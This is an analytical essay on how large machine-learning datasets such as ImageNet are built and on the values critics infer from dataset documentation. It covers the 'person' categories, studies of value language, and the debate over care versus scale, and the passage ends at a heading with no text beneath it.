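# The values built into large machine-learning datasets, and the critique of how datasets are made

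## How datasets are made, and what it means to say they hold values

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, sentences or recordings, that people assemble so that a computer can find patterns in it. To make a program that recognises cats, engineers give a learning algorithm thousands of photographs, usually labelled, instead of writing rules about ears and whiskers. The algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs match the labels. The examples a model learns from are its training dataset. A benchmark dataset is a fixed set of test examples that researchers use to score and compare models. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) explain in *Lines of Sight* that a model trained only on photographs of cats indoors will struggle with a cat in a yard, and that its score will not reveal the problem if the test photographs were also taken indoors.

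Some researchers argue that the makers of large datasets build their own priorities into them, often without saying so. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how datasets are made. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, is the usual example, partly because its makers documented their methods more openly than most.

A team at Princeton and Stanford led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li announced ImageNet in 2009, and it grew to 14,197,122 photographs in 21,841 categories. From 2010 to 2017 the team ran a yearly contest on a subset of 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest in detail. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto cut the error rate (the share of photographs whose correct label is missing from a model's top five guesses) to 16%, from about 25% for the leading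 systems a year earlier. Many researchers date the current era of AI from that result. People use "ImageNet" to mean both the full collection and the subset, a confusion that the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns about. The distinction matters here because the categories that later caused a scandal were outside the subset.

### From task to upkeep

Making a dataset starts with a task. ImageNet's makers wanted programs to name the object in a photograph, and for the contest they gave each photograph exactly one correct label. A picture of a desk may show a lamp, a keyboard and a cup, so someone has to decide which one the label names. An older dataset, LabelMe, let annotators outline whatever objects they liked and name them in their own words. This describes a scene better but makes a contest harder to score. *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, which examined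 ImageNet's design choices with human studies, found that a noisy collection process can make a benchmark systematically differ from the task it is meant to represent.

The team took its categories from WordNet, a database of English that the psychologist George Miller developed at Princeton in the 1980s. WordNet groups synonyms into "synsets", one per concept, and arranges them in a tree, so that a chair is a kind of seat and a seat is a kind of furniture. Li found it partly by chance, when she arrived at Princeton in 2007 and met the linguist Christiane Fellbaum, who introduced her to it. Using WordNet saved the team from drawing up its own list, but it also brought in thousands of nouns that nobody had chosen with photographs in mind. The makers first chose the contest's 1,000 categories by drawing synsets at random and discarding the obscure ones. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with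 dog breeds to test finer distinctions, so 120 of the 1,000 are now dog breeds. The list would have been different if the team had started by asking which thousand things people most need a computer to recognise.

Software then collected images by sending each synset's words to several image search engines, adding variants ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and repeating the queries in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Most large datasets begin with this kind of web scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. Hanna and colleagues recount that Li later described using changing network addresses to get past sites' anti-scraping safeguards. Nobody asked the people in the photographs for their consent. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) hold up the Casual Conversations dataset as a first step towards a different approach. Its makers paid people who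 had agreed to take part and who supplied their own age and gender labels. That method would hardly have produced 14 million pictures in the two and a half years that ImageNet took.

Search engines of the time were only about 10% accurate, so people had to check the results. The team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. More than 50,000 workers checked over 160 million candidate images, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019). A worker saw a target concept, its definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of pictures, and clicked on every picture that contained an example of the concept. At least ten workers voted on a first sample for each category. An algorithm then calculated how many agreeing votes the remaining pictures needed, which was more for "Burmese cat" than for "cat". The votes determined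 the ground truth, the labels that researchers treat as correct.

Two choices in this procedure are easy to miss. The first was to ask workers to confirm a label without suggesting alternatives, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out. When Russakovsky and colleagues report that 99.7% of sampled labels were right, they therefore mean only that the named thing is in the picture, and another label might describe the picture better. The second choice was the voting threshold. Other researchers later rebuilt a test set from the published recipe, and *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of dataset research, reports that different thresholds for agreement gave vastly different collections.

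Cleaning means removing duplicates, broken entries and outliers. Ciston (2025) argues in a field guide to working with datasets that calling an example an outlier means deciding what counts as normal. ImageNet's makers put much more effort into checking labels than into finding duplicates. By Luccioni and Crawford's counts, about 1.35 million of the images in the 2011 release were duplicates.

The team then released the data free for non-commercial research and education, but kept the labels of the contest's test images secret so that competitors could not train on them. It could instead have screened applicants, or released the object categories and withheld the categories for people. The last step is maintenance, which has no set deadline and often no budget. Someone has to correct errors, retire old versions and record what changed. One proposed form of record is a datasheet, a structured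 document that describes why and how people made a dataset. For most of ImageNet's first decade, its categories for people remained as WordNet had supplied them.

### The dispute over ImageNet's "person" categories

The full ImageNet had 2,832 categories under the heading "person", containing about 8.3% of all its images. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen examined these categories in *Excavating AI* (2019). They found a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser", a young woman on a beach towel under "kleptomaniac", many racial and sexual slurs, and separate categories for assistant and associate professors. They also built ImageNet Roulette, a website that ran visitors' photographs through a model trained only on the person categories. Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019) reported that some visitors got the label "woman", others "microeconomist",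 and others racist labels.

Crawford and Paglen criticised more than offensive labels. They divided a training set into three layers: the overall scheme of categories, the single category, and the single labelled picture. At each layer, someone makes a contestable assumption. Anyone who labels a man's photograph "debtor" assumes that people divide into visible types, that debtors are one of those types, and that this man belongs to it. Deleting slurs or adding more faces from an under-represented group leaves most of these assumptions in place. In Crawford and Paglen's view, no one can label pictures of people from a neutral standpoint.

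The clean-up began before Crawford and Paglen's essay came out. Yang and colleagues, a group that included Li, date the start of their project to September 2018. They disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019 and announced their findings two days before the date on the essay. Paullada and colleagues describe the removal as a response to Crawford and Paglen, but the dates make it unlikely that the clean-up started that way, and the essay mentions images vanishing in January.

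Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories as unsafe, either because the word was offensive in itself or because it could offend when misapplied, as labels for religion or sexual orientation can. Crowdworkers then rated the remaining 1,239 from 1 to 5 for how easily the word calls up a mental image. Only 158 scored 4 or more, so the makers' own review kept fewer than 6% of the categories.

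Yang and colleagues also explain how categories with no visual content passed the original vote. A search engine returns the most distinctive pictures for a word, and workers tend to answer yes, so the category "Bahamian" filled with people in traditional costume. Good scores on such a category prove little. Their classifier recognised "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times) with 89% accuracy because the category was full of pictures of old artefacts.

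The makers told Wired (2019) that the offensive categories came from the size of the task, and that researchers had used only a fraction of the person images. The second point is fair, since the contest subset has just three categories of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), and it bears on how much harm the offensive categories did. Size is a less convincing explanation of how those categories got in, because the makers chose how large the dataset would be.

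In March 2021 the ImageNet team announced a version of the contest images with blurred faces and said it had removed 2,702 person categories (ImageNet 2021). (The category counts in Luccioni and Crawford imply 2,674; neither source explains the difference.) Luccioni and Crawford found that "stranger" and "friend" remained, though both describe a relation that no photograph of one person can show, and that 25,593 images from the 2011 version's labels had stayed in under different ones. Only one of 65 ImageNet-trained models in a large public library had used the new version, although 20 of them came out after its release. The survey covers one library, and its results can't be extended to commercial systems, but it shows that a team has little control over a dataset once copies are in circulation.

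Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removals as a first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would settle the deeper issues, in a statement printed by The Art Newspaper (2019). Luccioni and Crawford go further and argue that labelling anybody's identity from a photograph is a mistake in principle. They are plainly right about "stranger" and "debtor", but their argument is weaker for "scuba diver", where the picture shows the activity. Yang and colleagues hint at a possible solution when they ask whether "person interacting with a basketball" would be a better category than "basketball player". Such a label describes what someone is doing without making a claim about their identity.

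### What an embedded value is

An embedded value in a dataset is a priority of the people who made it. It shows in what they choose, reward, report and leave out, whether or not they state it. The clearest evidence is a trade-off in which the makers gave up one good thing for another. Some earlier datasets recorded whether the edge of the picture cut an object off. Russakovsky and colleagues skipped this "in favor of annotating more images and more object instances", openly putting quantity above detail. When makers don't state a priority, as is usual, a reader has to infer it from a pattern of choices, because a single omission may be due to an oversight or a lack of money.

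The idea that the things people make can carry priorities is older than machine learning. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that technologies can be political in two ways. Some settle an issue between people that a different design could have settled another way. Winner's best-known example is the low overpasses on Long Island's parkways, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly ordered to keep out buses and the poor and Black New Yorkers who rode them. Later scholars have disputed that story, partly because the rules already barred buses from those roads. Winner's better example is the mechanical tomato harvester developed by University of California researchers. It was economical only on large farms, and the number of Californian tomato growers fell from about 4,000 to about 600 in roughly a decade, though nobody had planned this. Other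 technologies, Winner thought, are inherently political because they require or strongly favour a certain form of authority. The standard example is the atom bomb, which needs a strict chain of command.

A dataset is political in the sense that it settles an issue. When Li's team adopted WordNet, it settled for everyone who later downloaded the full ImageNet whether a debtor is a kind of person who can be recognized by sight. As with the harvester, nobody had to intend this, and another team could have chosen differently. It is harder to show that datasets are inherently political, though two arguments about particular kinds of dataset come close. One is Luccioni and Crawford's view of identity labels. *Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) makes the other, observing that deep learning needs data and computing power on a scale that only large companies and major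 universities can obtain.

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star made a parallel argument about classifications in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), which draws on the international list of diseases and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa, among other systems. They argued that every category gives weight to one point of view and silences another. They thought this was unavoidable and not bad in itself, but it has consequences, which are heaviest for people who fit the scheme badly. They also described naturalisation, in which people stop noticing that anyone made a classification once it works. Naturalisation seems to explain better than malice why the category "kleptomaniac" stayed online for ten years.

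Researchers brought these ideas to machine learning between about 2018 and 2021. Fairness research had been measuring who was missing from datasets, such as darker-skinned people from collections of faces. Science studies, the social study of how scientists work, asked who had decided what to collect and why. Denton, Hanna and colleagues joined the two in a programme they call a genealogy of datasets, after the philosopher Michel Foucault's method of tracing how a practice came to seem natural. It has four questions:

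- How do makers describe and justify their decisions?
- Under what historical conditions did they build a given benchmark?
- How does a benchmark become authoritative, and what does that do to research?
- What are the present routines of collecting and labelling data?

The group's history of ImageNet, *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021), found three assumptions throughout the makers' papers and talks: that more data is better, that a computer can construct meaning from labelled pictures, and that the work of labelling can stay hidden. The history draws on texts by the makers and other machine-learning researchers, but none by the people who did the labelling, mostly because the historical record contains little of their writing. Its method can't easily close that gap.

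An embedded value is different from statistical bias, though the two are easy to confuse. Statistical bias is a systematic gap between a dataset and the population it is meant to represent, and makers can reduce it without changing the values in the dataset. After critics showed that its software often failed on darker skin, IBM assembled nearly a million photographs for its Diversity in Faces dataset and balanced them by skin tone, age and gender. Crawford and Paglen note that the dataset still sorted everyone into male or female and used people's photographs without their knowledge.

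Whether a dataset breaks the law is also a separate question from what values it holds. Copying openly licensed photographs may be legal and still put speed ahead of consent, and a community archive that took great care over its contributors could still infringe someone's copyright. A dataset's values should also not be inferred from the values a trained model expresses. Those are tendencies in the model's outputs, such as what a chatbot recommends or refuses, and they depend both on the data and on what developers do afterwards. ImageNet Roulette, trained on one part of ImageNet, had hundreds of labels like "kleptomaniac", but a model trained on ImageNet's contest subset cannot call anyone a kleptomaniac because it has no such label.

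Critics have mostly described embedded values through four contrasts, which Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton named in *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), a study whose title adapts Winner's:

- Efficiency means getting the most usable data for the least time, money and labour, and care means slow, attentive treatment of the data, of the people in it and of those who label it, including upkeep after release.
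- Universality is the aim that one dataset should stand for the whole visual or linguistic world and serve any use, whereas contextuality means designing it for a stated place, time, community or use.
- Impartiality is the aim of removing human perspective from collection and labelling, while positionality is the way a person's social and professional position shapes what they notice and how they judge it.
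- Model work is designing and improving algorithms, and data work, which critics say the field rewards less, is making and maintaining datasets.

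## Inferring a field's values from its dataset papers

Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) drew these contrasts in *Do Datasets Have Politics?* from what the makers of image datasets had written about their work. They didn't interview the makers or watch anyone build a dataset. They therefore inferred from documents, and in large part from what the documents leave out, that computer vision (machine learning for images and video) puts efficiency before care.

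*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) had already argued that social and political values shape machine learning as a discipline, as well as the models it produces. But critics of datasets had mostly studied a few collections or one task, such as face analysis. Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna wanted to know what a whole field's datasets had in common.

### How the study worked

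The researchers started with 50,694 computer-vision papers published by the IEEE, an engineering society that runs most of the field's leading conferences. From the papers' keywords they made a list of tasks, such as pedestrian detection or gender classification. For each task they drew papers at random and noted which datasets the papers used. They then followed references to further datasets and added some from an existing list of face datasets, bringing the corpus to 487 datasets. Many of these entered the corpus because a paper had used them, so it leans towards datasets the field relied on.

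From the 487 datasets, they took the 13 with more than 4,000 citations and sampled another 100 in proportion to three types. Of the resulting 113 datasets, 47 are of faces, 25 of bodies and 41 of other things. They have 114 publications because ImageNet has two. The publications date from 1994 to 2020, with a median year of 2011.

The three researchers then coded each dataset for 95 variables, many of them factual, such as whether the pictures show people, who did the labelling, and whether the link works. For this they looked at websites, slides and the data as well as the papers. Next they searched the texts for what they call value language, meaning statements that suggest, often implicitly, that something is important or right. When ImageNet's makers stress that their labels are "accurate", for example, they imply that a good dataset has accurate labels. The researchers sorted such statements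 into themes like "realistic data" and "annotation labor and time costs", and based the four contrasts on both the themes and the counts.

### What the makers wrote and what they left out

These are the main counts from the first reading. A DOI is a registered code that still leads to an item after the item's web address has changed.

| What the documentation contained | Number of datasets |
|---|---|
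| Review by an ethics board | 5 of 100 with human subjects |
| Any mention of privacy | 5 of 100 with human subjects |
| Social make-up of the people pictured | 41 of 100 with human subjects |
| Any description of the annotators | 40 of 63 with human annotation |
| Annotators' demographics | 5 of 63 with human annotation |
| Whether annotators received pay | 4 of 63 with human annotation |
| A DOI | 3 of 114 |
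| A home in an institutional repository | 1 of 114 |
| A published link that still worked | 46 of 69 |
| Open data that was still downloadable | 59 of 80 |

Scheuerman and colleagues also counted paragraphs to measure how much of each paper was about the data. The average was 41%, but most papers were close to either zero or 100%. They read the cluster near zero as a sign that the field ranks model work above data work, and they write that most of the papers concentrated on algorithms. That claim is hard to reconcile with another of their counts, in which the dataset was the main contribution of 59 papers and a method the main contribution of 53. Their finding that 97 of the 114 papers included a new algorithm better supports their view.

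The papers' value language is in some ways better evidence than the counts, because people chose to write it. The Stanford Region Labeling paper advertises a total cost of under $250. The ImageNet paper claims the "most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". The paper on M3, a collection of biometric data, lists among the difficulties that some recruits had become reluctant to give fingerprints. A paper on a database of faces before and after plastic surgery reports that privacy concerns made such pictures hard to obtain, so the researchers took them from the web instead.

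These quotations don't show how common the attitudes were. For most themes, Scheuerman and colleagues list some datasets but give no count. They name eleven datasets whose makers dwell on the time and money that labelling takes, which is about a tenth of the sample if the list is complete. They do give a count for the view that data is essential to scientific progress, which appears in 18 of the 114 publications.

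They also single out four datasets for praise:

- CAFE, a set of photographs of children's facial expressions, had parental consent and ethics review. It was the only dataset in the sample with a home in an institutional repository.
- PPB, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, tests whether software that guesses gender makes more mistakes on darker-skinned women. Its makers explained how they chose the pictures, admitted the limits of using two gender categories, and relied on a dermatologist for the skin-type labels.
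- The makers of LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild) stated that no single distribution of faces is right for every use.
- The makers of NOAA Fisheries built it for one job, recognising live fish in fisheries, and chose images and categories to suit.

These cases show that dataset makers could have chosen differently at the time. CAFE is a slightly unfair comparison because psychologists made it, and their discipline routinely expects consent and ethics review. That supports the idea that a field's habits matter more than the virtue of a particular team. LFW, praised for admitting its limits, is also one of the eleven datasets whose makers complained about the cost of labelling, so datasets don't divide neatly into careful and careless ones.

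### A parallel study of influential papers

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, asked a similar question about machine learning as a whole. They examined the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's most prestigious conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Most of these papers offer a new method or a theoretical result, so the study shows more about the research culture that uses datasets than about the people who make them.

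Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and tagged every value that a sentence presented as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, so that they would notice if these were missing, and added other values as they found them. After tagging more than 3,500 sentences and merging near-synonyms, they had 59 values. The most common were performance (in 96 of the 100 papers), generalization (89), continuity with earlier research (88), numerical evidence (85), efficiency (84) and novelty (77). No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

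They found that 68 of the 100 papers named no societal need that the work might serve, and only 4 argued rigorously that the work was linked to one. One paper discussed possible harms and another mentioned them in passing. The other 98, including papers on identifying people in images and on swapping faces in video, did not mention any.

Birhane and colleagues also looked at what the popular words meant in use. Only 15% of the papers that prized efficiency valued needing few resources. Authors more often meant that an efficient method would let them use bigger models or more data. The group concludes that values of this kind favour whoever already has the most computing power, and notes that the share of papers with corporate authors or funding rose from 45% to 79% between the two periods. The two findings are consistent, but the study doesn't show that the companies caused the values.

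### The steps of the inference

Inferring a field's values from texts like these requires an argument with roughly four premises. Neither group states the argument in this form, and the last premise comes mainly from Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna.

1. Authors write about what they think matters.
2. If they leave something out, they give it a low priority.
3. If many papers mention and omit the same things, the field shares the priority.
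4. The field pursues the value it mentions at the expense of the value it omits.

A paper may not reflect its authors' priorities, because conferences limit the number of pages and reviewers look for new methods. In *Position*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) studied 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as diverse, and they attribute thin documentation partly to these constraints. The dataset was the primary contribution in only 40 of the papers, and the others had little room to explain how the data was gathered.

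Birhane and colleagues chose conference papers partly because limited space forces authors to decide what to emphasise. This is a good reply to the objection that page limits explain omissions, as long as the missing item is short. A page limit may explain why nobody wrote three paragraphs on the annotators' backgrounds, but not why a paper lacks one sentence reporting that an ethics board had approved the work. The objection is even weaker against Scheuerman and colleagues, who also checked websites, where there is usually no limit.

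The reply does change whose priorities the papers reveal. Birhane and colleagues say that authors write to win over reviewers, so a paper shows what its authors believe the community values. A researcher who cared deeply about consent might still cut the paragraph on it to get published. The papers are therefore stronger evidence against the field's system of rewards than against individual dataset makers. Scheuerman and colleagues similarly blame institutions as well as authors.

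Papers that were almost entirely about a dataset had plenty of room to discuss pay, privacy and ethics review. If they left these out too, lack of space can't be the main reason for the omission. Scheuerman and colleagues don't report that comparison, but anyone could make it using the coded data they published.

### When silence is informative

An omission is stronger evidence of indifference when a conscientious team would probably have mentioned the subject. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of indifferent teams write nothing about ethics review. If 90% of conscientious teams mention it, silence is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, times as likely from an indifferent team as from a conscientious one. But if the custom is to leave such matters out and only 20% of conscientious teams mention them, the ratio falls to 0.95/0.80, about 1.2, and silence is almost no evidence either way. Adding more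 papers helps only if the teams decided independently what to mention, because a hundred papers that follow one custom are closer to a single observation.

The counts in the table differ a lot by this standard. On ethics review, Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2023) note in *From Human to Data to Dataset* that many review boards, including those at American universities, don't treat scraping public web data as research on human subjects. A team that scraped photographs may have had no review to report, even if it followed every rule. A paper's silence about ethics review is then weak evidence about the team, though one can fairly object to the boards' rule.

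The count of papers that say whether annotators were paid, 4 of 63, has a different weakness. The authors labelled 9 of the 63 datasets themselves, and students labelled 6. Another 23 used outside workers, mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and few readers would conclude that those workers went unpaid. The important missing information is how much they earned, which the count doesn't measure.

Silence about consent is much more revealing, because getting permission from thousands of people is slow and expensive, and a team that had done it would be unlikely to leave it out. The 2023 study examined 125 datasets of people, compiled from websites, public places and public records, and found only two whose makers mentioned consent. In three other cases, the makers defended scraping by saying that people had uploaded their pictures voluntarily, so their position doesn't have to be inferred. Scheuerman,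 Weathington and colleagues are more cautious about copyright in the same study. Of 109 datasets scraped from the web, 36 came with some mention of the original licences, and the researchers concede that the other 73 teams may still have complied with them.

Dead links are even stronger evidence, because they show what happened to a dataset, not just what somebody wrote about it. A third of the links in the papers had stopped working. This is partly because half the papers were about ten years old or more, but upkeep should have prevented it.

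Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna acknowledge that people do things they don't write down, and cite studies of laboratories that found this. They argue that an omission from a dataset paper still matters, even when the missing thing is present in the data, because it shows what the makers didn't think worth reporting. This reasoning supports claims about what the field discusses, but not claims about conduct, such as how makers treat annotators, for which interviews with dataset creators are better evidence. The 2021 article moves rather freely between the two kinds of claim.

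### Who did the reading

The first author did most of the coding for the 2021 study. The three researchers each coded five random datasets from one another's shares, discussed the differences, and ran automatic checks for contradictory entries. They chose not to calculate how often they agreed, arguing that the coding required an understanding of how vision datasets are made and that individual cases were open to dispute. Many qualitative researchers would accept this reasoning for themes. It is less persuasive for yes-or-no items, such as whether a paper mentions an ethics board, though mistakes are also least likely on those items.

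To measure agreement, Birhane and colleagues had two people annotate 40% of the papers. The two agreed 87% of the time, but most values are absent from most sentences, so two people guessing would often agree too. The usual correction is kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance. Theirs was 0.45, conventionally called "moderate". On the ordinary formula, these figures imply that chance alone would produce about 76% agreement, but this is only a rough guide because they used a variant for items with several labels. Agreement about which values were the most common overall was much better, at 0.80 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

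So readers disagreed about which values a particular paper expressed but largely agreed about the collection as a whole. If the same holds for dataset papers, a second team would probably confirm the 2021 study's broad findings but dispute many of its readings of individual papers.

Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna expected a more basic objection, that vision researchers might not recognise these values as their own. They describe their backgrounds (human-computer interaction, computer science and sociology), state that all three did the work at Google, and accept that their perspective influences their interpretation. They argue that declaring their standpoint is a strength, because other researchers leave theirs hidden. Citing the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they add that having a standpoint doesn't make research less reliable.

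The defence is consistent with their view of datasets, since people who don't regard disagreement among annotators as mere error have less reason to want an agreement score for their own coding. But readers can use a declared standpoint only to see where mistakes are likely, and somebody still has to look for them. "The field values impartiality" is a claim about other people, and the researchers could have asked some of them. Publishing the codebook and the coded data does more to answer the objection than the statement about backgrounds, because it lets a sceptic recode the same papers.

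Neither study included another field, so neither can show whether the patterns it found are specific to computer vision. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) compared subfields by using word lists to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer vision stood out for performance, generalizability and novelty. Efficiency was more typical of computer architecture and operating systems, while researchers in human-computer interaction and the ethics of computing mentioned efficiency and novelty less, and openness more.

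These results support the idea that fields have distinct priorities, and the emphasis on generalizability fits the claim about universality. They don't particularly support the claim that efficiency is characteristic of vision research, but they don't refute it either, because few of the abstracts describe datasets, and praise for a fast algorithm is unrelated to cheap labelling. Birhane and colleagues had also warned that keyword methods favour values that are easy to spot.

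The age of the material limits what anyone can conclude about the present. The 2021 sample has a median year of 2011, so about half of it predates the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Most of it is older than the first proposals for standard dataset documentation. The papers Birhane and colleagues studied stop in 2019, so their 98% figure describes work from before NeurIPS began requiring a statement of possible social consequences in 2020.

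### Whether one value costs the other

Saying that a field values one thing "at the expense of" another is a stronger claim than saying it values the first "more often than" the second, because it implies a trade-off. Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna took the neglected value in each pair largely from their own research area, social computing, where context and positionality are established concerns. That is a reasonable way to choose what to look for, but it means they had partly settled on the pairs before anyone had shown a trade-off. A copyright lawyer reading the same papers might have contrasted efficiency with ownership.

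The evidence that favoring one value means giving up some of the other varies from pair to pair. It is clearest for model work and data work, since pages given to one can't be given to the other, though this shows a trade-off in space and not necessarily in effort. For efficiency and care, there are documented cases, such as the plastic-surgery database, whose makers found that people's privacy was an obstacle and worked around it. Universality and contextuality largely exclude each other within one dataset, since a collection designed for fisheries can't also represent the whole visual world. But a field can have both kinds of dataset, and the sample contains both.

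Impartiality and positionality are the least convincing pair of dominant and supposedly silenced values. CAFE's makers reported that half of their 100 raters were men and half women, and gave the raters' ethnic make-up. Scheuerman and colleagues think this was meant to suggest that the labels would be less skewed. If so, the makers disclosed who the raters were to look more impartial. PPB's makers likewise cited a dermatologist's training as a reason to trust the labels, so in both cases information about the annotators' positions was used to support a claim of impartiality.

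A proper test would measure whether datasets that score high on one value score low on the other, but the 2021 study doesn't report any such correlation. The closest evidence comes from *TEDI*, in which Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) examined the documentation of 114 datasets that contain human voices, many of them video. Researchers collected most datasets of up to ten hours directly from people they knew, often in a laboratory. Above 1,000 hours, scraping dominated, and the documentation of scraped datasets had almost nothing on ethical matters beyond licences. Larger datasets therefore tend to come with less evidence of care. But volunteers have donated more than 30,000 hours of recordings to Common Voice, so the tendency reflects what teams usually do with the money and time they have, not a necessary effect of size.

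### Newer datasets

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2021 analysis, with its 95 variables and its search for value language, on newer vision or language datasets. Three studies from 2024 and 2025, including Jiang and colleagues' survey of abstracts, cover parts of the same subject.

The voice study is the closest in design. Hutiri and colleagues drew up 143 questions about what a dataset's documentation mentions, sorted them into categories such as consent, privacy and maintenance, and chose mostly datasets with more than ten citations by August 2024. They scored generously, passing a dataset in a category if its documentation satisfied any one question in it. Even so, the documentation for scraped datasets and those derived from earlier collections largely omitted privacy and consent, and very few teams had any process for removing records or retiring old versions. Pay was better documented,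 with just over half of the crowdsourced collections reporting whether contributors received any. That figure isn't directly comparable with 4 of 63, which covers annotators of every kind.

Hutiri and colleagues are also stricter about inference than the earlier study was. They treat a "no" as missing information, not as evidence of what the makers did, and leave any judgment of the dataset to an auditor. One of them, Scheuerman, was also the first author of the 2021 study, so the follow-up isn't fully independent.

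Zhao and colleagues include language datasets, which the 2021 study did not, and cover papers published up to September 2022. They found that 52.9% of the makers who presented their data as diverse explained why diversity was needed, and that about three-quarters seldom discussed the limits of their method. Among 21 datasets collected in real-world settings, 13 lacked information on where, when and by whom they were recorded. The sample consists of papers that advertise diversity or discuss bias, so one might have expected better reporting than average. The vagueness seems to have lasted, since *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) finds that papers don't always make clear which definition of diversity they use.

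The newer work extends the findings about omissions to speech and text. It adds less support for the four contrasts, because none of these studies looked for trade-offs between values in the makers' own words. Audits of newer documentation add more counts of the same type. Many of the largest models may have little documentation to study. Zhao and colleagues point out that people who use closed models can't inspect the training data or criticise how the developer assembled it. When a company publishes no dataset paper, commercial secrecy is enough to explain why, so a reader can infer very little about how much the company valued care or context.

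## Efficiency and care

Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna showed that the makers of vision datasets often write about cost and seldom about ethics review or annotators' pay, but they didn't show that saving money made anyone less careful. Efficiency is different from scale, which is the number of examples. A small dataset can be cheap too, but a team that wants billions of examples has to be efficient because it can afford only a tiny fraction of a cent for each one. Care isn't a quantity, and the critics' use of the word draws heavily on moral philosophy.

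### What care asks of a dataset maker

Feminist philosophers and psychologists developed care ethics from the 1980s onwards. They hold that morality is largely about responding to particular people who depend on one another, and they distrust theories that begin with impartial rules. The political scientist Joan Tronto, at first with Berenice Fisher, defined care as the work of keeping the world in good enough repair for people to live well in it. On this definition care is an activity and not a warm feeling, so an outsider can check whether anyone did it. Tronto divided it into four phases and added a fifth in 2013. Tronto wasn't writing about datasets, but the phases translate fairly easily:

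- Caring about means noticing a need. Before collecting anything, a dataset maker would ask who is in the pictures, who will label them and what could go wrong for either group.
- Taking care of means accepting responsibility for the need. Someone with a name and a budget would answer for the dataset, including after its release.
- Care-giving means doing the work competently. Someone would look at the data, and that person would have the right skills, such as child-protection experience for a filter against abuse images.
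- Care-receiving means finding out how the care worked for the people it was for. Someone harmed by the dataset could tell the makers, who would change it.
- Caring with means sharing the work and the decisions fairly over time, so that outside critics don't end up doing most of the cleaning.

Web scraping makes care-receiving especially hard. The makers have no contact with the people in the pictures, and most of those people never learn that the dataset exists.

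### Whether care can keep up with scale

In *Against Scale*, Hanna and Park (2020) argue that pursuing scale works against this kind of care. They write about the technology industry in general, not datasets. They define scalability as a system's ability to expand without substantive change, and "scale thinking" as the habit of prioritizing it. Scale thinking has three tenets: scalability is morally good, designing for it requires quantification, and designers achieve it by identifying and manipulating a system's measurable core elements. A scalable system needs interchangeable workers and similar users, so it poorly serves people who differ from the norm. They give the example of a salon for Black customers whose owner had to go to great lengths to get it listed on Yelp.

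As an alternative, Hanna and Park propose mutual aid, in which people meet one another's needs directly and try to change who controls resources. In 2020 the volunteer programmers of Bed-Stuy Strong, a mutual aid network in Brooklyn, built tools to strengthen ties between neighbours and chose not to design for expansion. Hanna and Park grant that it is reasonable to want to reach as many people as possible, but they don't explain how a project that has to serve millions should work. Their criticism best fits datasets whose makers apply one rule to everything, such as the same cut-off score for a wedding photograph and a medical scan.

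In *Care and Scale* (Seaver, 2021), the anthropologist Nick Seaver replies that care and scale are opposites only if people organise their work that way. Seaver spent several years among people who build music recommendation software. Brian Whitman, co-founder of The Echo Nest, had drawn care and scale as two axes of a chart instead of two ends of a line, so that a company could have plenty of both. Seaver calls this "decorrelation". At another company, a worker looked for errors in the artist data all day, and each correction reached every listener because the whole service drew on that data. The Yams, a small firm whose staff made each customer's playlist by hand, fell behind in its first week and later closed.

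Seaver also criticizes the companies. Whitman's chart was partly promotional, and care for the data did not address the complaint that streaming harms musicians' livelihoods. When a company makes care the job of a separate team, Seaver adds, that team is usually short of resources and loses when its goals conflict with growth.

These cases differ in how the cost of care grows with the dataset. Suppose a careful step costs F + cn, where F is the cost of setting it up, c is the cost of applying it to each example, and n is the number of examples. When c is close to zero, as with automatic face-blurring, a larger dataset lowers the cost per example. *DataComp* (2023), another huge collection of web images, used face-blurring, though its models could still classify faces by race and gender better than chance. When c is large, as it is if someone has to ask each person's permission, the total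 cost grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Seaver's reply is convincing for automatic steps, while Hanna and Park's argument is convincing for steps that need human attention every time.

### What eighteen dataset creators said

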